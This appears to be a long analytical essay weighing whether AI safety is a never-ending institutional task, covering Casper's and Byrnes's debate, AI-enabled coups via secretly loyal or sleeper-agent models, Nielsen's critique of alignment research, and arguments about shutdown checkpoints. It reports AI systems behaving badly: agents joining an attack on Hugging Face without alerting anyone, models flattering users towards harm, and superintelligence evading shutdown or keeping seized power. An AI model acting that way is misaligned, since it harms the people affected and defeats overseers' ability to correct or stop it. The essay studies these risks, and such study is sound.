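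The proposed halt is harder to reconcile with some of MIRI's other claims. A halt gains time, but MIRI thinks that aligning superintelligence could take several generations of researchers, so the agreement would have to survive many changes of government and last much longer than the twenty years that Bensinger called an amazing result in 2023. Someone would also have to decide when it was safe to resume. MIRI would require a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves, but it thinks the field has too few experts who can recognise a sound solution. A long halt would give the field time to train more of them and would remove some of the commercial pressure to approve a bad proposal, but governments and research institutes might still listen to the wrong people.

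## Is AI safety a never-ending institutional task?

MIRI's proposed halt would last until scientists agree that people can build superintelligence safely. Stephen Casper does not expect such a turning point. He is a computer scientist who develops safeguards for AI models and now teaches public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. In a March 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, he called AI safety an "ongoing, unsexy struggle".

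AI safety researchers often ask one another about their "timelines", meaning when they expect AI to match or exceed human ability. Casper thinks the question assumes that one critical moment will settle humanity's fate. In his view, powerful technologies usually bring a long series of problems that test whether people can adapt.

### Why Casper expects the task to continue

If AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. Casper considers a monopoly unlikely, because power is embedded in global structures that are hard to overthrow. In the 1940s nuclear weapons could have allowed a form of global control, yet no nation dominated the world. Important technologies have consistently spread, and he expects AI to do the same.

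Casper argues that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe arises from the combined effects of many systems and organisations, and if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. Once AI has spread, he thinks it almost inevitable that some leading developers will be malicious or reckless. Progress in alignment could even make matters worse by bringing powerful AI sooner and making it more useful to people who want to do harm.

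Casper also argues from the history of war and engineering disasters that an AI catastrophe would be very unlikely to come from people following the best safety practices of their time.

Casper's main example is nuclear technology, which almost always does what its users want, whether that is producing energy or destroying cities. The world is still in danger of nuclear war, for institutional rather than technical reasons. In June 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that getting through the 1960s had not made the world safe from nuclear weapons.

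Casper put the chance of doom from AI at 5% to 10% in that interview. He expects the yearly risk to be higher than usual while people get used to the technology, but without a dramatic peak, so surviving any particular decade would not be very reassuring. As an illustration, if the risk were 1% a year for ten years and 0.2% a year afterwards, the total risk would be about 10% in the first decade and about 10% again over the next fifty years. If the risk fell to nearly zero once somebody had aligned a superintelligence, the task would more or less end there.

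Since he expects the danger to last, Casper wants the AI safety community to give priority to building governments' capacity to deal with AI, to transparency and accountability, and to disaster preparedness. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* supports the last of these, arguing that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, for example by testing models before release, and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Everyone benefits from such preparation but only a few pay for it, so too little gets done. The paper proposes remedies adapted from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, including commitments made in advance and permanent bodies through which organisations can coordinate. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, a delay that a shared reporting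 channel might have shortened.

The nuclear analogy shows that a technology can be dangerous even when it does what its operators intend. It is less useful for comparing the technical danger with the institutional one, because a bomb has no goals. If warheads could choose their own targets, engineers would have faced a much harder problem, which good treaties would not have solved. The close calls that Sagan studied also suggest that Casper's description of the technical side as "virtually solved" is too optimistic. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years, partly because of treaties and controls on materials. AI models are software and much easier to copy, so Casper is probably right that they will spread further, but the nuclear record suggests that institutions can affect how far and how fast.

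### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who had told Krueger two years earlier that alignment is necessary but not sufficient, commented on the essay that he could not tell whom Casper was arguing against. He said practically every alignment researcher he could think of also talks about governance and about companies racing each other. Casper answered that large parts of the community act as though alignment were sufficient, including most people who study how to oversee more capable AI, interpret a model's internal workings, or deal with deception by models.

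Byrnes called this circular, because it selects people who do technical work and then observes that they do technical work. If actions were the test, he said, one could also point to MIRI, which had moved from alignment research to policy, and to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that was directing perhaps half of its people towards governance and outreach. Another commenter said they work on technical safety because that is where their skills are, but give almost all their donations to AI governance.

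Later events fit Byrnes's description of the field. In July 2026 Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* announced a new team at Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to strengthen institutions. But Casper also had a point about the community's habits, since people can believe that governance matters and still avoid confronting the companies that need governing. *What just happened?*, a 2026 post by an insider, describes a deep-rooted unwillingness to challenge powerful organisations and, until recently, a lack of criticism of AI companies.

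Byrnes also argued that alignment is necessary. Without it, he wrote, humanity will have a recipe for summoning ever more powerful "demons" that do not care whether people live or die. More and more people will get hold of the recipe, and using it will be very profitable. Casper's expectation that AI will spread strengthens this worry. If many developers have the technology, some will build systems they cannot align, unless somebody has found a cheap, easy-to-use method.

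Byrnes compared AI safety to safety in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. These laboratories follow biosafety levels from BSL-1 to BSL-4, the strictest, which involves equipment such as sealed suits and airlocks. According to Byrnes, the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still researching potential pandemic viruses under BSL-2 precautions, which he considers inadequate. He did not conclude that inventing BSL-4 had been a waste of time. He thought some people should make high containment cheaper and simpler, some should press laboratories to use it, some should argue against doing the research at all, and others should work on stopping bioterrorists.

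The comparison is a good answer to any suggestion that poor compliance makes safety methods useless. Compliance also depends partly on the methods, since a laboratory is more likely to adopt precautions that cost little. Casper accepted that BSL-4 was worth having, but said his complaint was that leading AI companies and their allies focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies.

### Is alignment already good enough?

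During the exchange, Casper said he does not think safety requires people to get better at alignment, because it is "more likely than not that we're already sufficiently good at it". The essay had only implied this. Byrnes thought the claim belonged in a separate post. He could agree that institutions were in a bad state while strongly disagreeing that alignment was easy.

Byrnes wrote that, to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both develop adequate safety practices and make sure that the relevant people follow them. He considers all of these very hard.

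For a company building superintelligence, the chance that the project goes safely is the chance that adequate practices exist, multiplied by the chance that the company follows them if they do. Suppose these are 60%, in line with "more likely than not", and 30%, which gives an 18% chance of going safely. Raising the chance of compliance by ten percentage points would add six points to that, while raising the chance that adequate practices exist by ten would add only three. But if adequate practices have just a 10% chance of existing, the same increase in compliance adds one point, and the same increase in the chance that they exist still adds three. So the case for putting institutions ahead of alignment research is much weaker if alignment is far from good enough.

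Someone pessimistic about alignment can put laws first, as MIRI does, but a halt to AI development that is meant to be temporary still requires someone to do alignment research.

Casper supports the claim mainly by observing that few catastrophes would involve best practice, but this could be true even if best practice barely reduced the risk. Suppose nine companies ignore best practice and each has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a tenth follows it and has an 18% chance. Only about one catastrophe in eleven would come from the careful company, mainly because only one of the ten is careful. Byrnes could therefore accept Casper's observation and still expect superintelligence to cause human extinction.

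Casper gave Shapira better evidence from three AI failures. In April 2025 the ChatGPT model GPT-4o became so sycophantic that it sometimes encouraged users towards suicide. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, and around the end of 2025 it let people make nude images of others. Casper argues that by the end of 2023 researchers already understood how to predict and prevent such failures. He adds that every other company seems to have done reasonably well at avoiding the GPT-4o problem, which supports his claim that it was preventable. He expects careless or malicious people to cause 10 or 100 catastrophes for every one that surprises a well-meaning developer who followed best practice.

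Casper pointed out that none of these failures involved an AI agent carrying out a complicated task, but the Hugging Face breach a month after the interview did. Better containment would have prevented the breach, which fits his view, but the agents' conduct made it harder to say that alignment was good enough even for current models.

Casper's claim also has to hold for systems that nobody has built yet. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic says that the field is still working "on 'easy mode'" because models are not really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agree that the difficult part will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Such systems may not be far off. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Casper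 has suggested that intelligence may have a fairly low ceiling, which would make the future more like the present, but he gives little direct evidence that today's methods will work on much more capable systems.

Casper has nevertheless become more opposed to alignment research. He told Shapira that he supports pausing AI development and would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Shapira, who puts the chance of doom at around 50%, already campaigns for a pause and complains that alignment teams do too little. He begged Casper not to start arguing that they should do less.

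Casper still spends about half his time on technical work, mainly on safeguards that are hard to remove from openly published models. This fits his expectation that AI will spread. The proposal to halt research on aligning superintelligence is riskier. It would do little harm if a pause lasted, but if the pause failed, developers would build superintelligence knowing less about how to align it.

### Will more capable AI make today's institutions obsolete?

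Another commenter rejected the idea that the task is never-ending, arguing that today's institutional problems will last a few decades at most. In this commenter's view, if people manage to control or align powerful AI, the prospects for global coordination will change completely, and if they fail, humanity will no longer be involved. The commenter expects humanity to hand over to a more intelligent successor within those decades, such as aligned AI or people with enhanced abilities. The commenter thinks greater intelligence is enough to solve most coordination problems.

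Casper took the disagreement to be about whether it was inevitable or desirable for ordinary institutions to lose control to a small regime. He thought this unlikely, and warned that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions. The commenter replied that the argument did not involve a small regime. Institutions would change as they had with democracy and the internet, and what mattered was whether they made good decisions, whatever form they took. Casper apologised for seeming to suggest that the commenter wanted humanity to lose control, but did not answer the clarified argument.

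One possible answer, from Poleg's *Intelligence is not the bottleneck*, is that people already have enough intelligence to solve many of their problems but cannot agree on who decides and who has to make sacrifices. For example, a central system for self-driving cars might relieve traffic by delaying some trips and sending some passengers on longer routes, but the difficulty would be getting people to accept it.

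A standard example from game theory shows where greater intelligence would not help. Two companies can each pause or race. If both pause, each gains 3, and if both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Whatever the other does, each company gains more by racing, so both race and gain less than if both had paused. Making the companies smarter does not change this, because they already understand their situation.

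If racing carries a fine of 2 and inspectors catch 40% of violators, the expected fine is 0.8 and racing is still the better choice. If AI raises the detection rate to 60%, the expected fine is 1.2, and pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. So more capable AI could solve this problem by making agreements easier to check. But somebody would still have to set the fine and collect it from powerful companies, and those companies would have to accept the inspectors.

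The commenter is therefore likely to be right about problems caused by ignorance or mistrust, if people stay in control of AI and use it to reach agreements rather than to defeat one another. Conflicts over who gets what could persist however much intelligence increases. Casper is right that the task is permanent only if power stays divided among actors with conflicting interests, and institutions can restrain them even when all of them have very capable AI. Putting institutions ahead of alignment research also makes sense only if alignment stays manageable as AI improves. Byrnes is right if alignment becomes much harder and people eventually build superintelligence.

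Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, takes a position between Casper's and the commenter's. They accept that people could leave many problems to aligned superintelligence, but argue that some problems will arrive before it can help and that some solutions take so long that people need to start on them early. The challenges they list include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. An autocrat who takes power before superintelligence arrives might well decide what it is used for. So the quality of today's institutions matters a great deal, even if they have only a few decades of influence left. Casper and the commenter could therefore support many of the same laws.

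### Rare failures and groups of aligned systems

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann gives a more technical argument for treating AI safety as an ongoing challenge. The argument starts from the premise that human values are not a single, fixed target, because people disagree, their views change, and AI may itself change the values by which people later judge it. Großmann also cites mathematical results showing that no general procedure can determine, for every sufficiently complex system, whether it will always behave as required. As the paper acknowledges, these results concern the worst case, so it may still be possible to verify a particular system built for a narrow task.

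The use of an almost perfectly aligned system on a very large scale is more relevant to Casper's argument. If each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million uses, and a failure is practically certain over ten million. Großmann adds that a failure may spread if AI systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of alignment.

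How much this matters depends on the damage a single failure can do. Courts and insurers can deal with regular minor harm, as they do with car accidents. If one failure could kill everyone, almost any failure rate is too high. But that is also a reason for more alignment research, because a system that fails less often is less likely to cause such a disaster. The argument therefore supports Casper's claim that the work will not end but counts against his claim that alignment is already good enough. The argument also applies to institutions, since a regulator who almost never makes a mistake will still make some over a century.

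Großmann also argues that individually aligned systems may behave badly as a group. In one of the experiments cited, Shen and colleagues compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents, all built on models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but worse by ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population to the opposite opinion. Bajaj and colleagues showed that changing the order in which a group's members interacted could substantially change its decision, even with the same models and instructions.

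As Großmann points out, none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies show that training each agent separately is not enough with current methods, but they do not show what groups of better-aligned agents would do. The Hugging Face attack does not show this either, because its agents were not well aligned individually.

Predictive policing is a clearer example of harm from a system that works as designed. Software sends more police to an area, where they observe more crime. The software learns from the new records and sends still more police. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can run out of control even if the records are accurate wherever police are present. To correct it, somebody has to examine the whole arrangement, including how the police use the software.

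One reply is that researchers should learn to align groups of AI systems as well as individual ones. Großmann thinks the same problem would then return at the next level, where those groups deal with people and institutions. This is a good reason to expect the task to continue, but it does not show that laws are the best remedy at each level. The paper suggests both technical measures, such as simulating how AI agents cooperate and compete, and institutional ones, such as keeping whoever deploys an agent identifiable and accountable.

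Großmann criticises MIRI for writing as if alignment could be solved once and for all. But MIRI is mainly trying to prevent extinction, a much narrower aim than preventing every harm from AI. Großmann answers that nobody can identify all the routes to catastrophe in advance. Even if that is true, it is no reason to put less effort into a route people have already identified.

### Whose interests does the focus on alignment serve?

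Casper argues that alignment gets the attention it does because the AI safety community is full of people trained to solve well-defined technical problems, and because the focus is convenient for AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic, but they mostly present the danger as a problem of alignment. The work they say will prevent a catastrophe could also bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

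In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch argue that attention to far-off catastrophes "conveniently" avoids threatening companies' profits. They reason that profits are safe if superintelligence remains controllable and irrelevant if it kills everyone. They also argue that companies can use safety research to appear responsible while avoiding accountability for more immediate harm. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that examines the social effects of automated systems, prefers to assess AI's effects on fundamental rights and to investigate data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI.

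Some alignment research helps companies sell things. In 2023 The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* described much of it as "building a product that people will pay for". Will Rinehart (2026) sees an advantage in this, arguing in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release better models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If so, companies will pay for a good deal of this work themselves, and charities and governments could spend their money elsewhere. But this applies best to what Jha and colleagues call task reliability, which customers notice. Customers cannot easily tell whether a future system would resist being shut down, so companies have less commercial reason to study that.

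Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to commentators who made a cruder version of the charge, suggesting that companies warn about extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or get smaller rivals banned. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all these stories "clearly false" and says such plots would be very stupid. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

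Alexander also points to people who gave up money or jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Company leaders were giving warnings before their companies existed. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017 he was already worried that competing developers would neglect safety.

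This evidence is enough to reject the idea that companies invented the danger. The survey figures show that a great many researchers outside companies are concerned. They do not compare these researchers with those inside companies, so they cannot show that outsiders are "just as concerned", as Alexander claims. Müller and Spielkamp object that expert probabilities about unprecedented events are only personal judgements. That is a fair objection to using the figures to measure the risk, but Alexander uses them to show what researchers believe, and personal judgements are the right evidence for that.

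His reply mostly doesn't address Casper's charge. Casper also believes that AI could be catastrophic, but he objects to the remedy that companies emphasise, and an executive who sincerely fears AI may still prefer a remedy that lets the company carry on. The survey does not help here, because people who want more safety research may also want stronger laws.

Several other critics also make arguments that do not depend on bad motives. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that company insiders believe their own warnings but sees no reason for everyone else to believe them. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Vitalik criticises a plan, defended by Alexander, in which well-intentioned companies build powerful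 AI first and use their lead to make it safer. He thinks this is much the same as openly trying to dominate. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Critics of AI safety have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated have promoted the claim that warnings about AI are a corporate influence campaign. He concedes that many groups warning about AI are also well funded. Even a professor of public policy benefits when people believe that policy is what matters. Pointing out these interests does not help us determine how hard it is to align a superintelligence.

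Motives matter when outsiders have to take a company's word. A developer that declares its model safe enough to release stands to gain from being believed, and few outsiders can check the claim. It is also reasonable to consider a company's interests when predicting whether it will pay for expensive precautions. Casper's charge is therefore a good argument for the transparency and accountability he wants, but it gives almost no support to his view that the world needs less alignment research.

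## When aligned AI serves the wrong people

Casper's claim that alignment is not sufficient is easiest to examine when the AI does exactly what its controller wants and the controller is the danger. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They consider the danger comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself, and much more neglected.

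### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

Anyone who seizes power needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and most other people have to go on working. Any of these groups can refuse, so even an established dictator depends on their cooperation. AI that could fight, administer and do engineering would remove this check. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little, because the ruler could replace the strikers with AI. The ruler could later replace those who helped with the coup as well. The forum essay *Alignment is not all you need* describes the economic side of this as a "power distribution problem". Even if every AI system does what its user intends, whoever controls the systems essentially controls what the world can produce.

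Davidson and colleagues discuss AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They describe three ways such AI could make a coup easier, and a plotter could combine them.

The most open way to seize power with AI is to build systems that are loyal to one leader. A head of state could press for military AI that puts the leader's commands above the law. Armies would be cautious about weapons that need no human soldiers, but they could rush to adopt them if they feared falling behind a rival. A leader could also start with civilian systems, using loyal AI for surveillance, censorship and targeting opponents, and take full control later.

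The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company that had replaced most of its researchers with AI could order the AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already made demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their goals until they can act on them. Because the researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, the models are weak evidence about whether it would arise by accident. They are better evidence about coups, because a plotter would also plant it on purpose.

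Finally, a few people might keep the best AI for themselves. A company whose AI had begun to improve itself could pull far ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive, or a minister, could restrict access on security grounds. One person might then have the help of millions of systems that outperform human experts. These systems could design new weapons without human engineers who might alert the public, hack into military robots already in service, or search a constitution for loopholes. That person would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

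Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. The American government merges advanced AI research into one project under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his staff with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The army later deploys drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He begins by trying to prevent what he sees as misuse, so a character check when he was appointed might not have revealed a problem.

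The analysis is strongest on why the number of people involved matters. If a plot needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody exposes it is more than 99%. If it needs five people, the chance is about 5%. Replacing the other 495 with copies of one AI model may add very little to that chance, because copies tend to make the same choice. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none of them told a person.

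Davidson and colleagues are less certain whether anyone would gain so large an advantage. They say the danger is greatest if one project has much more powerful AI than its competitors, or if armies use fully autonomous weapons. If several developers remain close in capability, each can examine the others' systems with tools of similar quality, which makes a hidden loyalty easier to detect.

### Safeguards against a coup

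Under the proposed technical safeguards, developers would audit their models for secret loyalties, monitor what the models do, and secure the training process against tampering by insiders. Under the other proposals, developers would be open about what their AI can do, governments would oversee developers, and software would enforce the terms on which anyone may use a model. All these safeguards have to be in place before AI can give real help with a coup.

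The people these safeguards are meant to restrain are also the ones with the power to remove them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but they argue that nobody could remove all of them alone, that well-run safeguards are harder to argue against, and that leaders may never think of seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. They also argue that today's leaders do not know who would win, so each has a reason to support protection against the others.

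This last argument is weaker for a leader who expects to win. A reader of their post described a "cynical world" in which leaders respond to the danger by installing their own allies in AI companies, or by racing harder so that any coup favours their side. Government oversight could make that easier if the head of state alone controlled it. Involving a legislature, courts and outside auditors as well would preserve a protection that AI would otherwise remove, because a plotter would have to persuade more people.

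### Nielsen on the power of superintelligence

A ban on coups would deal with only one use of the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) gives. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that this power is the fundamental danger, whether people or machines use it. He thinks the usual emphasis on rogue AI has had two bad effects. People who find a machine rebellion implausible dismiss the whole risk, and people who take it seriously go to work on alignment.

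Nielsen's main worry is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet. But the knowledge of biology that would let an AI cure diseases would also be of great use in making them worse, just as quantum mechanics contributed to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some technology of this kind remains to be discovered. Nielsen uses the example of fire to answer people who feel that destruction on that scale must be expensive. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, yet in 2014 fire cost the United States about $55 billion in losses and another $273 billion in protection.

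An aligned AI might refuse to help a terrorist, but Nielsen expects others to build systems that would help. Armies will want AI without restrictions, and so will some idealists who value knowledge. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. In 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly published model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

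Nielsen also makes the stronger claim that alignment research has probably increased the danger. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Paul Christiano developed from the mid-2010s with safety in mind. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted products in history. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race for superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it anyway. He advises people who care about safety to work on what the market neglects, such as new institutions, defences against dangerous technologies, or a pause. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

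The history of ChatGPT supports part of this, since RLHF helped make a product that attracted enormous investment. It is much harder to say how far RLHF brought superintelligence forward, because somebody else might have made chatbots polite a year or two later. The size of the effect matters. If a line of research lowered the chance of an AI takeover by ten percentage points and brought superintelligence forward by a year, it would do harm overall only if an extra year of preparation would have lowered the risk by more than ten points. Nielsen estimates neither quantity. Like Rinehart's argument about competition, his idea of market-supplied safety does not cover research whose results customers cannot see.

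Steven Byrnes, a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, objected that one AI system might come to dominate the world, in which case alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making superintelligence safe, and one likely to be well funded. He admitted that the effects of alignment work are complicated, because it has probably sped up progress towards a single dominant system while reducing the chance that one will emerge. Byrnes's point is sound if the system acts on good values of its own, but if it obeys whoever carried out a coup, successful alignment imposes that person's goals on the world.

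### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Nielsen's complaint is mainly about timing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many alignment techniques would increase the risk of misuse even if they had no effect on the pace of progress. Anyone who wants to carry out a long plan with AI needs it to follow instructions reliably, and alignment techniques make it do so.

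RLHF shows how this works. It has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. They adjust the original model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly.

Companies usually tell the people in the first step to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to everyone, including someone planning an attack. A model that rambles or makes things up would be little help to an attacker, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless. Training for harmlessness is meant to stop the model from helping people do harm, but users often get round it with cleverly worded requests, and a little further training can undo it.

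A model's designers don't need to trick it, because they decide which answers count as better. If they rewarded obedience to one general, the same three steps would produce a model that obeyed the general. Constitutional AI, a variant in which a language model does the judging instead of people, makes this cheaper. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

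RLHF therefore makes an AI less likely to ignore its operators and lets them do more with it. In principle, developers could avoid this problem by aligning AI with the interests of everyone it could affect, so that nobody is left out and open to exploitation. But in practice a particular group trains the system, and another group can later retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that a tradeoff is plausible but not inevitable. They examined only a few techniques and describe the matter as speculative.

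They also looked for measures that would lower one risk without raising the other. Research on robustness, which makes a model behave consistently when it receives strange or hostile input, could prevent some misuse without giving operators new ways to direct the model. Most of their other examples are social, such as reducing competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, and making companies liable for harm. They leave out more public funding for alignment research because it would involve the same tradeoff.

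This is a good argument for combining alignment research with governance, but a poor one for leaving AI misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not use it that way, since they think misaligned AI of this power could disempower humanity. They also think that misuse depends more on social conditions than a sudden AI takeover does. Once someone has released a system with the goal and the ability to overpower humanity, laws can no longer restrain it, whereas laws, rivals and disloyal colleagues can restrain a human plotter for longer.

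### Is human frailty the real problem?

A coup may seem to confirm a common view in the media, that the thing to worry about is people and not superintelligence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this view into an explicit argument. By human frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, including ignorance, carelessness and selfishness. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

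1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on such scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues find the fifth premise the least convincing, because society can work on both problems at once and may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which frailties matter most. They also doubt the first premise, because researchers working separately might each act reasonably and still produce results that become dangerous when combined. A defender could call this failure to cooperate a frailty too. But on such a broad definition,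 almost every harm from technology comes from human frailty, and the premise doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

They also question the second premise, because people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most respected AI researchers, disagree wildly about how dangerous AI is, so at least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong.

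Coups are the best case for the argument, because the first premise is plainly true of them. No coup happens unless somebody wants power and others fail to stop it. Yet the fifth premise fails even here. To find a secret loyalty, auditors must detect a goal that a capable model is hiding, and researchers need the same ability to prevent an AI takeover. Someone who worries only about human plotters therefore still has a reason to fund research on detecting hidden goals.

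### Would people have many chances to intervene?

Another popular argument accepts that superintelligence is possible but holds that people could stop it at several points. Steven Pinker gave a short version of this in 2018, advising anyone who fears a malevolent, all-powerful computer not to build one. In the form that Swoboda and colleagues give it, the argument has three premises:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
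2. These include decisions about whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

It follows that people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well. Swoboda and colleagues reject the third premise for every checkpoint after a superintelligence exists. A superintelligence might earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, obtain weapons by hacking, and keep copies of itself in many places in case someone tried to shut it down. They find the first decision, whether to build it, more promising. But people would have to recognise the danger before they built it, and cooperate to stop. AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and no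 leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

Their objection to the later checkpoints relies on a strong definition of superintelligence, as far better than people at planning and persuasion as well as science. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any system could have such an advantage, so they would still count the later checkpoints. But under any definition, the checkpoint argument concludes only that people can prevent a catastrophe. Almost nobody denies this, and it doesn't establish how likely they are to do so. OpenAI's staff, for example, had several opportunities to prevent the Hugging Face breach, and it still happened.

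The argument works better for coups in one respect. A plotter might use AI well short of superintelligence that could not escape a shutdown, and the plot would depend on visible decisions, such as an army buying autonomous weapons. But the premises refer to "people" as if they all wanted the same thing. In the story about Reeves, the plotter is responsible for guarding the most important checkpoint.

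### Could a would-be ruler control the AI?

People who hold the technical-difficulty view answer fears of an AI-enabled dictatorship by arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would serve no human ruler. Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the book's case by comparison with space probes. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before a probe arrives, and a mistake can destroy it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that controlling a superintelligence would be like the hardest of these missions, but harder. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking for the cynical explanation of why company leaders want superintelligence, Malo Bourgon of MIRI likewise began with the condition that its builder "retained the ability to control it".

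Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that nobody could use an unaligned AGI to set up a totalitarian state. If the technical-difficulty view is right, a successful human dictatorship based on superintelligence is therefore unlikely. But a plotter who wrongly believed that the AI was loyal would still put it in charge of an army, and the AI could then keep the power for itself. The argument also does not apply to weaker systems, which might be able to help with a coup well before AI is too capable for its makers to control. A plotter would need their obedience only until the coup had succeeded.

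Davidson has suggested that one person ruling the world might be worse than AI takeover, but also that coups would deserve attention even if they were only a tenth as bad, because so few people work on preventing them. In the discussion under the post on AI-enabled coups, a reader replied that a coup might end the race that makes AI takeover likely. Suppose a coup destroys 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover destroys all of it, and a successful coup rules out a later AI takeover. Preventing a coup is then worthwhile only if the chance that an AI takeover happens instead is below 10%, and many people who study the risk put that chance higher.

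The answer in the same discussion was that a coup would not usually happen instead of an AI takeover. A plotter has to trust AI with weapons and cannot ask many people to watch it, since most of them would oppose the plan, and this would give a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to take over. If the AI handed power back to the plotter, alignment had probably gone well, and an AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. The objection is that a misaligned AI might keep the human leader as a figurehead for a while, for example to deal with other countries.

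The answer is convincing, since the calculation requires the chance of AI takeover in worlds where a coup would have succeeded, and that chance is probably lower than average. But the answer does not show that every safeguard against coups is harmless. Audits for hidden goals should reduce both dangers, but a measure that made it harder for staff to shut down or correct an AI might protect against a plotter while making an AI takeover more likely.

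### Could the AI refuse to take part?

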